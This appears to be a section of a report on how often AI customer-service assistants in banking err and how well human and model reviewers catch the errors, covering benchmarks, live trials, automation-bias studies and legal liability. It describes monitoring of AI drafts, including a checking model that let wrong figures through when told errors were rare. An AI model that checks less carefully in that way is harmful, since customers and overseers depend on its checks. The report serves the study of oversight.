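In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can apply a bank's rules when they must find the relevant documents themselves. They built τ-Banking, a simulated bank with 698 documents about its products and procedures, for Sierra, which sells customer service agents. Each of the 97 tasks requires information from about 19 documents on average, and some require more than 30 actions. A model completes a task only if it leaves the bank's database in exactly the correct state.

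At the benchmark's release in March 2026, the best system completed 25.5 percent of the tasks on one attempt. No system completed more than 13.4 percent on all four attempts. Giving models exactly the documents they needed raised the best score to only 39.7 percent, so searching was not the main difficulty. Models often misapplied rules even when they had the text.

Shi and colleagues used language models to sort the failures. Roughly 23 percent involved poor searches or unjustified assumptions, as when a customer asked which account paid the highest referral bonus and the assistant considered only credit cards. About 15 percent involved products that affect each other. In one case, the assistant recommended a savings account with a promotional bonus although another paid a higher basic rate. In around 4 percent, the assistant accepted a customer's claim without checking it, such as one customer's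 statement that the bank had approved all her disputes.

Newer models do better. In an update, Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed 37.4 percent of the tasks on one attempt and 20.6 percent on all four. If its failures were pure chance, it would complete only about 2 percent of the tasks four times in a row, and if they depended only on the task, both figures would be the same. Its failures are therefore partly random and partly due to the task. One fix to the manual or the instructions can remove an error that recurs every time, but an assistant that gets the same question right only some of the time may pass a bank's tests and then fail a customer.

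The highest scores so far come from the testing company Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which puts Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3 percent, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5. Even the best model on that list fails almost half of the tasks. The gain since March may partly come from changes in the test, because the benchmark had reached version 1.0.1 by July, according to *Learning on the Job* (2026), and testers use different search tools.

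These tasks are much harder than writing most customer messages, and the score depends almost entirely on the database. An assistant can therefore pass if it completes the task but misstates a fee, and fail if it explains everything correctly but forgets a step. The benchmark is good evidence that complex account work still needs close control, but weak evidence of how often letters contain errors.

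### Error rates from live services

Chua and colleagues found hallucinations in fewer than 1.5 percent of cases at Ryt Bank, a live bank, but nobody outside the bank can tell how they were counted. A better measurement comes from outside core banking. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at the technology company T-Tech that answers questions about a referral programme, in which customers earn bonuses for bringing in friends. The assistant looks up records and rules and replies directly, but it cannot change anything.

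For eight days, T-Tech randomly assigned conversations to either this assistant or an older bot with scripted dialogues. The assistant handled 17,745 of them. Professional assessors then reviewed samples and found at least one error in 9.3 percent of the new assistant's conversations and 25.9 percent of the old bot's. A separate review of 722 conversation segments found critical errors in about five, or 0.7 percent. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.6 percent. The company had decided beforehand to accept any rate below 5 percent.

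Invented facts were probably a small part of the problem. In a separate review of 800 conversations, only 0.6 percent of the assistant's answers contained a factual claim that its sources didn't support. During development, the assessors had also seen answers that confused the person who sent an invitation with the friend who received it, or left out when a bonus would be paid. The assistant was also known to tell the invited friend what bonus the inviter would get, a minor case of revealing another customer's data.

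These are the most useful figures from live use because people, not another model, judged real conversations. The comparison was with an old bot, though, not with employees, who also make mistakes. Referral bonuses are also a narrow subject, and a wrong answer about one usually does less harm than a wrong answer about a loan. At the same rate of critical errors, the hypothetical bank with 10,000 messages a day would send about 70 seriously wrong ones daily. A bank might accept that rate for questions about bonuses, but probably not for complaints or questions about contractual rights.

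### Why a benchmark score is not a firm's error rate

Published error rates range from under 1 percent to over 90 percent, mostly because they measure different things. Researchers choose difficult cases because they can't compare models using a test that every model passes. Huyut's first pilot had simpler questions and a shorter manual, and between 97 and 100 percent of cases were correct in every harness. He then made the tasks harder. Neither version measures the error rate a bank would see, because each bank receives its own mix of easy and hard questions.

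Suppose a model is wrong on 0.5 percent of simple questions and 30 percent of questions about deadlines. If half of a benchmark's questions are about deadlines and the rest are simple, the model's error rate is about 15 percent. If only one in twenty of a bank's messages is about a deadline, its error rate there is about 2 percent. The model is no safer for a customer asking about a deadline, because it still gets 30 percent of those questions wrong.

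Error rates also depend on the rest of the system. Stoianov and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to check their assistant's answers to 500 difficult conversations for unsupported statements and broken rules. It flagged 68.6 percent of the answers from the unmodified model, Qwen3.6-27B, and 8.6 percent after they trained the same model for the job. A published score for the original model would have been almost useless for predicting the finished assistant's performance.

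Benchmarks can also make a system look better than it will be at a firm. The manuals they use are usually complete and up to date, so they hardly test how a system handles outdated policy. Real customers misremember dates, attach the wrong documents and ask three things at once.

Even a perfectly measured average is little help in judging a single message. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) calculates that if each of ten statements in an answer has a 90 percent chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35 percent. In practice, one misunderstanding early in a letter tends to make everything that follows from it wrong, so errors cluster in fewer letters and each bad letter is worse.

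### Why rarer errors may be harder to notice

Better models make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be harder to find. A reviewer who checks 400 drafts a day will read 40 faulty ones if a tenth are wrong, but only one every two or three days if one in a thousand is wrong. At the lower rate, she has less reason to expect a fault in the draft in front of her. Random sampling also takes longer to pick up a wrong message when fewer are wrong.

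The remaining errors also tend to be the ones that earlier checks couldn't detect. By calculation from Huyut's results, forbidden loan withdrawals made up about half of all violations without the reviewing model and about four fifths with it, because the model removed many of the other violations but not these. An employee who takes over after such a check receives fewer faulty drafts, but a larger share of those faulty drafts contain a subtle counting error, stated confidently.

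Customers can still receive fewer wrong messages after a model improves, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose 500 of 10,000 drafts are wrong and reviewers catch half, so 250 wrong messages go out. After an upgrade, only 50 are wrong and reviewers catch a tenth, so 45 go out. But the reviewers now stop five errors instead of 250 for the same pay. That might justify 24 salaries if the five errors are wrongly refused insurance claims, but not if they are misstated opening hours.

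### The measurement that would settle the dispute

The studies above measure how often systems fail, but not how much human approval improves the messages customers receive. To measure that, a bank could draw a random sample of real questions and handle them as usual, without telling reviewers which drafts are in the sample. For each question, it would keep the model's first draft, the version that passed the automatic checks and the version an employee approved.

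Specialists who had seen none of the versions would first work out the correct answer from the customer's records, the rules in force that day and the log of actions. They would then mark every error in each version, including missing warnings and false reports of actions, and estimate its cost to the customer. Employees would also write replies from scratch to a random share of the questions, so that the model's error rate could be compared with theirs.

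The important figure is the residual error rate, the share of messages still wrong after every check. The bank would calculate it with and without the employee's approval, separately for each kind of message, and give costly errors more weight. If serious errors are as rare as they were at T-Tech, a sample of 5,000 questions would include only about 35 of them, so a single bank might need to collect cases for months or pool them with other banks.

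If approval prevented much harm even in messages that seemed routine, the bank should keep requiring approval for every message. If nearly all the benefit came from a few recognisable kinds of message, such as refusals of complaints and answers about deadlines, it should require approval only for those. If approved messages were hardly better than those that had passed only the automatic checks, the bank could stop requiring approval with little loss to its customers.

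## Whether reviewers catch the errors

Approved messages can only be better than unapproved ones if reviewers notice the faults in the drafts. The number of wrong messages that customers receive follows from a short formula:

errors sent = messages × draft error rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose a bank's model writes 10,000 drafts a day, 2 percent of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 60 percent of the wrong ones. The bank then sends 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 80 wrong messages a day, a residual error rate of 0.8 percent. These inputs are illustrative. In the table, only the share caught changes.

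| Share of wrong drafts caught | Wrong drafts stopped per day | Wrong messages sent per day |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | 40 |
| 60% | 120 | 80 |
| 30% | 60 | 140 |
| 10% | 20 | 180 |

In the last row the bank still pays for 10,000 approvals a day.

Less careful review can also cancel out the gain from a better model. If an upgrade halves the draft error rate to 1 percent but the share of errors that reviewers catch drops from 60 to 20 percent, the bank still sends 80 wrong messages a day. The formula gives equal weight to a misstated fee and a wrongly refused claim, and it leaves out cases where reviewers turn a correct draft into a wrong one.

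### Automation bias

The main reason to expect reviewers to catch only a small share of errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the two kinds of mistake it produces: people follow incorrect advice, or they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A bank employee makes the first mistake when she approves the wrong "yes" to the loan customer. She makes the second when a letter lacks a required warning and she approves it because nothing on her screen flags the omission.

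A related problem is complacency, in which people monitor a machine less well once it does most of the work. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) uses attention to explain both complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly studied separately. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. An employee who approves drafts between phone calls is in this position.

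This research began long before language models. Their fluent, confident text could plausibly make the bias worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

### Why attention falls as drafts improve

When most drafts are good, a reviewer may read them less carefully without being lazy, because each minute of checking finds fewer errors.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a model from search theory to work out how long a reviewer should check a draft. In his example, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find a fault if the draft contains one. Repairing it takes 10 minutes, and dealing with it later, if she misses it, takes 600. Catching a fault therefore saves 590 minutes, and each minute of checking has about a one-in-five chance of finding a fault that is there. Checking is worthwhile only if the draft error rate is above 5/590, or 0.85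 percent. If it is, she should keep checking until the chance that the draft contains a fault she has missed falls to 0.85 percent, which takes 5 × ln(draft error rate ÷ 0.85%) minutes.

With Lijo's numbers and 10,000 drafts, the results are as follows.

| Draft error rate | Checking time per draft | Share caught | Wrong messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 7.8 minutes | 79% | 85 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 85 |
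| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 85 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 50 |

As the share of wrong drafts falls from 4 to 1 percent, the bank saves seven minutes per draft, but its customers receive as many wrong messages as before. Customers benefit only once the model is so good that checking its drafts is no longer worthwhile.

This reviewer is ideal because she knows the true error rate and counts all 600 minutes, even though most of them fall on the customer or on a colleague in complaints. If she counted only 100 of them, the threshold would rise to 5.6 percent and she wouldn't check any of the drafts in the table. She also checks nothing if she trusts the model too much. If 2 percent of drafts are wrong but she believes only 0.2 percent are, all 200 wrong messages go out.

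The figures depend on Lijo's assumptions, including that a draft has at most one fault that matters. Under other assumptions about how quickly people find faults, the number of wrong messages rises or falls as drafts improve, but trusting the drafts too much still never leads to more checking or fewer errors. Lijo has not tested the model on people, so it shows how attention could fall but not how far it does.

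### Faults that principals approved

FINRA requires a principal at a US broker to approve communications before the firm files them, but its staff still find many that are noncompliant. Firms filed 4,501 communications before using them between 2023 and 2025, and FINRA staff found 24 percent of these noncompliant, compared with 10 percent of the 172,898 that firms filed after first use.

New firms account for most of the higher failure rate. Brokers in their first year must file widely distributed communications before using them, and 889 of 1,295 such filings failed. Excluding those filings, the failure rate for communications filed before use falls to about 6 percent. FINRA believes that its review helps new firms learn the rules, which suggests that their filings may have failed because the principals who approved them misunderstood the rules, a problem that careful reading would not fix.

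These percentages show that approval misses some faults, but not what share it catches. To calculate that share, FINRA would also need to know how many faulty drafts the principals had rejected or corrected. FINRA's 10 percent could mean that 50 percent of drafts were faulty before approval and the principals caught four faults in five, or that 11 percent were faulty and they caught one in eleven.

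FINRA counted only the communications that firms had to file, so the filings are not a random sample of what brokers send. Filing requirements depend on the product, the content and the age of the firm. Principals may also take more care over material they know a regulator will read. The staff's objections ranged from misleading claims and inadequate risk disclosure to technical violations, so many of the faults may not have harmed investors. FINRA doesn't separate AI-generated text from text that employees wrote.

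### Doctors reviewing drafted replies

An experiment can measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, because the researchers know which drafts are wrong. However, experiments on bank or insurance employees reviewing generated messages are hard to find. The nearest study in finance is *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026), which gave each of three experienced loan reviewers a fictitious applicant's documents without telling them that the researchers had altered them. It tested whether reviewers recognise doctored evidence from a customer, which is a different task from checking the bank's own letter, and three reviewers are too few to estimate a rate.

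Medicine offers a closer parallel, since many doctors now answer patients' online messages with the help of AI drafts. In 2025 Biro and colleagues simulated this with 20 practising primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area, as Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. Each doctor reviewed and edited 18 drafted replies to common questions. Four of the drafts contained significant errors:

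- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

At least 65 percent of the doctors missed each error, and just five of the 20 noticed the problem with the sick child. Only one doctor corrected all four drafts. Together, the doctors caught at most a third of the errors. If reviewers at the hypothetical bank caught a third, the bank would send about 133 wrong messages a day instead of 80.

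Between 35 and 45 percent of the doctors sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least another 20 percent must therefore have edited the draft but left the error in place. A bank that takes its employees' edits as proof of careful reading could be badly mistaken.

Afterwards, 90 percent of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 percent thought the drafts were safe to use, although more than a fifth of the drafts they had just read contained a significant error. Their opinions were almost useless for judging the tool's safety, and a bank should expect the same of its own reviewers' opinions.

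The doctors' task was quite similar to that of a bank's reviewers. They were professionals checking a plausible reply to someone else's question, and outdated vaccination advice resembles a reply based on last year's fee list. The percentages are less applicable to banking. The patients were fictitious, so the doctors may have taken less care than in their own practices. On the other hand, 22 percent of the drafts were wrong, and a bank's reviewers might be less alert if only 2 percent were. Recognising a blood clot from a patient's message also takes more judgement than checking a withdrawal date. The simulation also doesn't show how many mistakes the same doctors would have made in replies they wrote themselves.

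### Experiments with a comparison group

To measure how wrong advice affects judgement, researchers need to compare people who receive it with people who don't. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports such a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, held between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

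The physicians who received only correct recommendations averaged 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received wrong ones in three of the six cases averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. A wrong recommendation probably lowered the score for a case by more than that, because both averages include the three cases in which both groups received correct advice. If the whole loss came from the three faulty cases, scores in those cases were about 28 points lower.

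*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect and showed how much experience helps. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
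|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a test with only correct suggestions would hardly have distinguished novices from experts. A bank that pilots a drafting tool on easy questions may also unintentionally start its reviewers on correct drafts, as the researchers did with the first ten mammograms.

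*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with 20 radiology residents, likewise found that those with more training were far less susceptible. Experience in the subject seems to protect people better than a short course about AI like the one the physicians in Pakistan had taken. A bank that replaces its experienced complaint handlers with junior staff who only approve drafts would lose some of that protection.

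The problem also occurs outside medicine. Lijo discusses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business consultants a task chosen to be just beyond what the AI could do well. Consultants with AI help finished faster than those without it, but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Lijo notes that they may have trusted the tool too much, or seen little reason to check carefully because mistakes in the experiment had no consequences for them.

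### Evidence from working clinics

Doctors in real clinics edit or ignore many of the replies to patients that a model drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of generated replies and reports that in live pilots, few clinicians used the drafts and nearly all drafts needed editing before they were sent. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York used only 19.4 percent of the drafts.

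*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. Software could barely distinguish the two sets, which suggests that the physicians had not copied the chatbot's conclusions.

These results make it unlikely that professionals approve everything by reflex, but they measure how often people used or changed a model's text, not how many errors they missed. Biro's doctors also edited faulty drafts without correcting the errors. The doctors in these clinics could ignore a draft and write their own reply, and many of them knew the patient, much as Morgan Stanley's advisers know what a client said in a meeting. A bank employee with a queue of strangers' questions and a target for approvals per hour has neither advantage, so the simulation is probably the better guide to her work.

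### Planting errors in the queue

A bank can test its reviewers by adding drafts with known faults to their queue and counting how many they catch. The sending service has to block these drafts even if a reviewer approves them.

If the reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the true share is probably between 50 and 70 percent. That is precise enough to show whether human review works at all, but not to judge individuals, because an employee who catches six of ten could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 30 to 80 percent.

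The planted errors also need to resemble real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and acknowledges that nobody knows how closely these match the errors in real papers. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions he had created by deleting information from a paper. A bank that plants only wrong dates and misspelled names would not learn whether its reviewers notice a missing warning.

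Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. If 2 percent of drafts are wrong, a reviewer who checks 400 drafts a day meets eight errors. Planting eight more would double that to 16, and Lijo's model predicts that she would then check for longer. But the experiments above used planted errors only to measure performance, and none tested whether planting them improves it.

### Showing the sources

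The evidence that a model's explanations of its drafts help reviewers catch errors is poor, though many firms would like to provide them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify.

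*Trusting the Tool* cites research that helps to reconcile these findings. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the model's output is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. A paragraph in which the model argues that the loan customer is still within her period gives the reviewer more to take on trust, whereas the calculated last day of the period lets the reviewer check the claim in seconds.

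In Lijo's model, if better screens halved the time needed to find a fault, from 5 minutes to 2.5, a bank with a 2 percent draft error rate would send 42 wrong messages instead of 85. The reviewer would also spend slightly less time on each draft, 3.9 minutes instead of 4.3. These figures are predictions, and none of these studies compared reviewers of customer letters with and without sources on the screen.

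Sources can't reveal a sentence that should be there and isn't, so the reviewer also needs a list of what the message must contain.

### Limiting how much people review

I found no experiment in finance or medicine that tests a cap on drafts per hour, though such a cap seems an obvious remedy and would address the US bank regulator's concern about reviewers who have no practical ability to intervene. Parasuraman and Manzey's finding supports a different measure, giving reviewers no other work while they review.

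A bank could also vary the work. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, it is well established that returning control to people from time to time can prevent complacency. The software could withhold the draft for every twentieth question and have the employee write the reply herself. With the earlier figures of six minutes to write a reply and one to approve a draft, this would raise the average time per message from 60 to 75 seconds. It would also keep her in practice, and the bank could compare employees' own replies with the model's. The research concerns people who monitor automated systems, so it may not fully apply to reviewing customer messages.

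The simplest way to reduce the staff's review work is to avoid producing drafts that nobody needs. The New York system produced a draft for every patient message, including the 80 percent that received no response, and each draft added to what the staff had to review.

Careful review may take longer than a bank expects. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on research that compared generated replies with real ones from a large rural health system. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend more time editing a draft than writing the reply themselves. When editing a message would take longer than writing it, a bank would do better to let employees write it from the start.

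### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 60 percent of wrong drafts independently, together they catch 84 percent, and the hypothetical bank sends 32 wrong messages instead of 80. It still sends 80 if both reviewers overlook the same errors. Two employees with the same training and the same screen will probably overlook many of the same errors, and each may read less carefully because she relies on the other. None of the experiments described here tested pairs of people on generated drafts.

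Some evidence supports combining systems. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. They caught partly different errors, so adding a different model helps more than adding a second copy of the same one. A second copy did nothing for Huyut's loan withdrawals. However, Litvak didn't count false alarms, and a bank that combined several systems would have to deal with the false alarms from all of them.

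*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial of this kind of second opinion for people who had to make the final decision. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, together with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. Each rating was an average of ratings from three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

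This trial is the best evidence for any of the remedies because it was randomised and gave people deliberately wrong advice. A bank could copy the design quite cheaply by having other models rate each draft before the reviewer opens it. The danger is that reviewers will miss errors in a draft wrongly given a green light, since people tend to miss problems that a machine hasn't flagged. The trial also tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell which produced the result.

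A language model reviewing drafts can also check less carefully when told that errors are rare. Lijo had a model check nine figures in each of a set of business briefs against company filings. When he told it that the drafting model's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of the briefs. It let none through when he gave it the true rate. A bank should therefore instruct its guard model to check every claim, and should not tell it that the drafts are usually good.

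### Requiring a reason or an answer

Some firms may want reviewers to write down why they approved a message. None of the studies here tested whether this helps reviewers catch errors, and there is reason to doubt that it does. An employee with hundreds of drafts to approve will soon find a phrase that fits them all, such as "checked against policy", which would lengthen the log without improving the review.

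Asking the employee for an answer before showing the draft has more support. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on a machine's advice if they have to decide for themselves first. For the loan customer, the screen could show the question, the signing date and the rule, and ask the employee whether the customer can still withdraw. The draft would appear only after the employee had chosen yes or no, and the software would hold the message if the draft disagreed with that choice.

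Having the employee work out the answer independently takes away much of the benefit of the draft, because that is often most of the work. It also suits only questions with short answers. A bank could reasonably reserve it for deadlines, refusals and other messages where most of the harm comes from one wrong word. It won't catch the error if the employee miscounts in the same way as the model, because their answers will match.

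### An experiment on the reviewers

Comparing messages with and without approval would show how much one bank's reviewers contribute. The bank would have to experiment with the review process to find out whether their attention falls as drafts improve, and which remedy prevents it.

A bank could take questions for which specialists had already established the correct answer and mix faulty drafts answering them into the ordinary queue. It would randomly assign reviewers to queues in which 5 percent, 2 percent or 0.2 percent of drafts are wrong. Half of each group would see sources beside each claim. Reviewers should know that the queue contains planted errors but not how many. The bank would record how many errors of each kind they caught, how long they took and how many correct drafts they spoiled.

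The experiment would have to last long enough for reviewers to get used to the quality of their queue, and a session with 18 drafts is too short for that. The bank would also need nearly 400 faulty drafts in each group to reliably tell a 60 percent catch rate from a 50 percent one. Ten reviewers who each read 400 drafts a day would see 400 faulty ones within a week if 2 percent were wrong, but would need about ten weeks at 0.2 percent. Because results from the same reviewer tend to be similar, the bank would actually need more drafts and more time.

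The 0.2 percent group matters most for the future of draft-only mode, because its queue resembles the one a much better model would produce. If that model drafted 10,000 messages a day, 20 would be wrong. Reviewers would protect 12 customers a day if they still caught 60 percent of the wrong drafts, and two if they caught 10 percent.

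## What an unchecked wrong message costs, and who answers for it

Whether it is worth paying reviewers to protect two or twelve customers a day depends on what the wrong messages would have cost those customers.

### One customer's loss

The cost to the loan customer depends on what she does after reading the bank's "yes". Suppose she borrowed €20,000 over five years at 9 percent and wants to switch to a loan at 6 percent. Her credit union offers one and would also pay her bank's €200 early repayment charge, but only if she signs by 20 October. An online lender offers the same rate and sends the money a day after signing, but it wouldn't pay the charge. On 16 October, the bank tells her she can still withdraw, so she expects no charge. She ignores the credit union's offer and signs with the online lender on the 17th.

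She then replies to the bank to start the withdrawal, as its message told her to. On 5 November an employee reaches her request and tells her she was too late. By then the credit union's offer has expired, and her right to withdraw from the new loan ended on 31 October. She can still use the new money to repay the old loan, but the bank's mistake has cost her about €290, made up of the €200 charge and about €90 in interest on the old loan since the new money arrived.

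Nearly all of this loss comes from the delay. If the bank had corrected its answer on 19 October, she could have withdrawn from the new loan, paying a few euros in interest, and accepted the credit union's offer.

The loss could be much larger. If the bank's message didn't mention that withdrawing means repaying the €20,000, she might spend the new money on something else. She would then owe about €800 a month on two loans instead of €415 on one, and a mortgage lender that saw both might turn her down.

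### The same error for 5,000 customers

Suppose the model gives this wrong answer to 50 customers a day for 100 days before anyone notices. If one in ten of these 5,000 customers acts on it and loses €290, their losses total €145,000.

The bank doesn't know which 500 lost money, or even which 5,000 received the wrong answer. The wording varies, so searching for one sentence won't find every case. At 10,000 messages a day, the bank has to search a million messages, pick out those about withdrawal and compare their dates with the signing dates in the loan records. If software narrows the million to 20,000 and an employee spends three minutes on each, the review takes 1,000 hours.

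Working out what each customer lost takes longer. The bank has to write to all 5,000, ask what they did after reading the message and check their evidence. At an hour per customer, that is another 5,000 hours. If an hour of staff time costs €40, the whole investigation costs €240,000, far more than the customers lost. This doesn't include the independent check the OCC suggests at the end.

The bank could avoid most of this work by paying €290 to everyone who received the wrong answer, but that would cost €1.45 million. Paying everyone makes more sense when the loss is small and nearly the same for each customer. If the model had misstated a €4 fee, refunding all 5,000 people would cost €20,000, much less than finding out who relied on the answer.

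Searching only the messages may also miss some customers, because a message can deny an action that the system has taken. Huyut points out that contact centres commonly check quality by sampling conversations, and that such a denial would look like a correct refusal to anyone who read it. The bank therefore has to search its log of actions too.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

To recover her €290, the loan customer would have to hold the bank responsible for what its software wrote. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia addressed that question in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a well-known decision on a small claim against an airline.

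Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot wrote that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was false, and the chatbot's reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought return tickets at full price and applied for the reduction within days. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt and the airline couldn't agree on a refund.

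Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission".

He treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, a customer has to show five things:

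- The firm owed her a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- She reasonably relied on the statement.
- Her reliance caused her a loss.

Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, so it made no difference whether the false information came from the chatbot or an ordinary page. Customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have paid the full fare to fly at short notice.

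He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (Two $10 slips in his addition seem to have made the damages $20 too low, so people get sums wrong in important messages too.)

The decision carries little legal weight because it comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind courts elsewhere. It also has nothing to do with finance. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to a mailing list for legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases to follow. Barry Sookman, a lawyer, is more positive in his commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), where he describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

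Rivers also left open some questions that matter to a bank. Air Canada gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked, and the chatbot may not have been a language model, since it answered Moffatt a few weeks before ChatGPT was released. Rivers didn't decide whether the airline's contract terms could have protected it, because Air Canada never supplied their text. He also didn't have to decide how much testing would count as reasonable care. A bank that had tested its system thoroughly might have a better defence than Air Canada did, but that defence would rest on the bank's own care.

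### Breaking the rules without a lawsuit

Few customers will go to a tribunal over €290, and each would have to prove their own loss, but a regulator can deal with all 5,000 messages at once.

US law prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to her decision, even if the firm didn't intend it to. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury, so an error that a model repeats can be easier to prosecute than one employee's slip. Legal 500 warns that AI errors about fees, rates or account terms may lead to such claims and related litigation.

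A US broker that sends a misleading claim about a fund breaks FINRA's content standards even if every recipient ignores it. Investors who rely on the claim and lose money may also seek compensation.

The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act bars US debt collectors from misstating the amount or legal status of a debt, and anyone they try to collect from can sue over a violation. The Act mainly covers firms that collect debts for others, but the general ban on deception also applies to a bank collecting its own loans. A collector can escape liability under the Act for an unintentional error if it maintained procedures reasonably designed to prevent that error. A firm with good checks could use this defence whether a person or a model made the mistake.

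"The AI wrote it" is therefore not a defence by itself. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), using AI changes neither a bank's legal obligations nor the standard for a violation. The bank chose the model, connected it to its customers and sent the message in its own name. Nobody can sue a model, so if the bank weren't responsible, the customer would often have nobody to claim from. The bank may be able to recover some of its costs from the model's supplier, but that depends on their contract and is not the customer's concern.

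Banks already apply a similar principle to customers who let AI agents into their accounts. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, Wells Fargo's terms have treated every transaction by a customer's agent as authorised by the customer since 24 November 2026, and JPMorgan Chase's new terms will have much the same effect from January. These terms may not always hold, because under US rules on electronic payments, as Crowell & Moring note, giving an agent access doesn't settle whether the customer authorised a disputed transfer. Even so, a bank that holds customers responsible for whatever their agents do is in a weak position to deny responsibility for its own chatbot.

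A wrong message can also make it easier for examiners to demand changes. One of their main tools is a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that the bank must address. Since 2 November 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can issue one only for an actual violation of law or for an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for material financial risk. If a poorly controlled chatbot doesn't pose enough financial risk, examiners may have to wait to issue one until it has broken the law, by which time customers have received the messages.

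### The CFPB's report on bank chatbots

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, reported in *Chatbots in consumer finance* (June 2023) that all ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots, and that about 37 percent of the US population had dealt with a bank chatbot in 2022. Much of the industry still used simple programs with preset replies.

The CFPB quoted complaints from customers. One said a bank promised in a chat to open a dispute and credit the money within 48 hours, then broke that promise and a second one. Another said the virtual assistant kept sending them in circles on the day their card payment was due, and that they expected to pay a late fee.

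These complaints give only the customers' side, and the first customer may have been chatting with a person. They show how bad service harms people, but the CFPB didn't estimate how often this happens. Many of the customers received no useful answer rather than a false one. Approving each reply would not have solved that problem, just as it would not have at Klarna.

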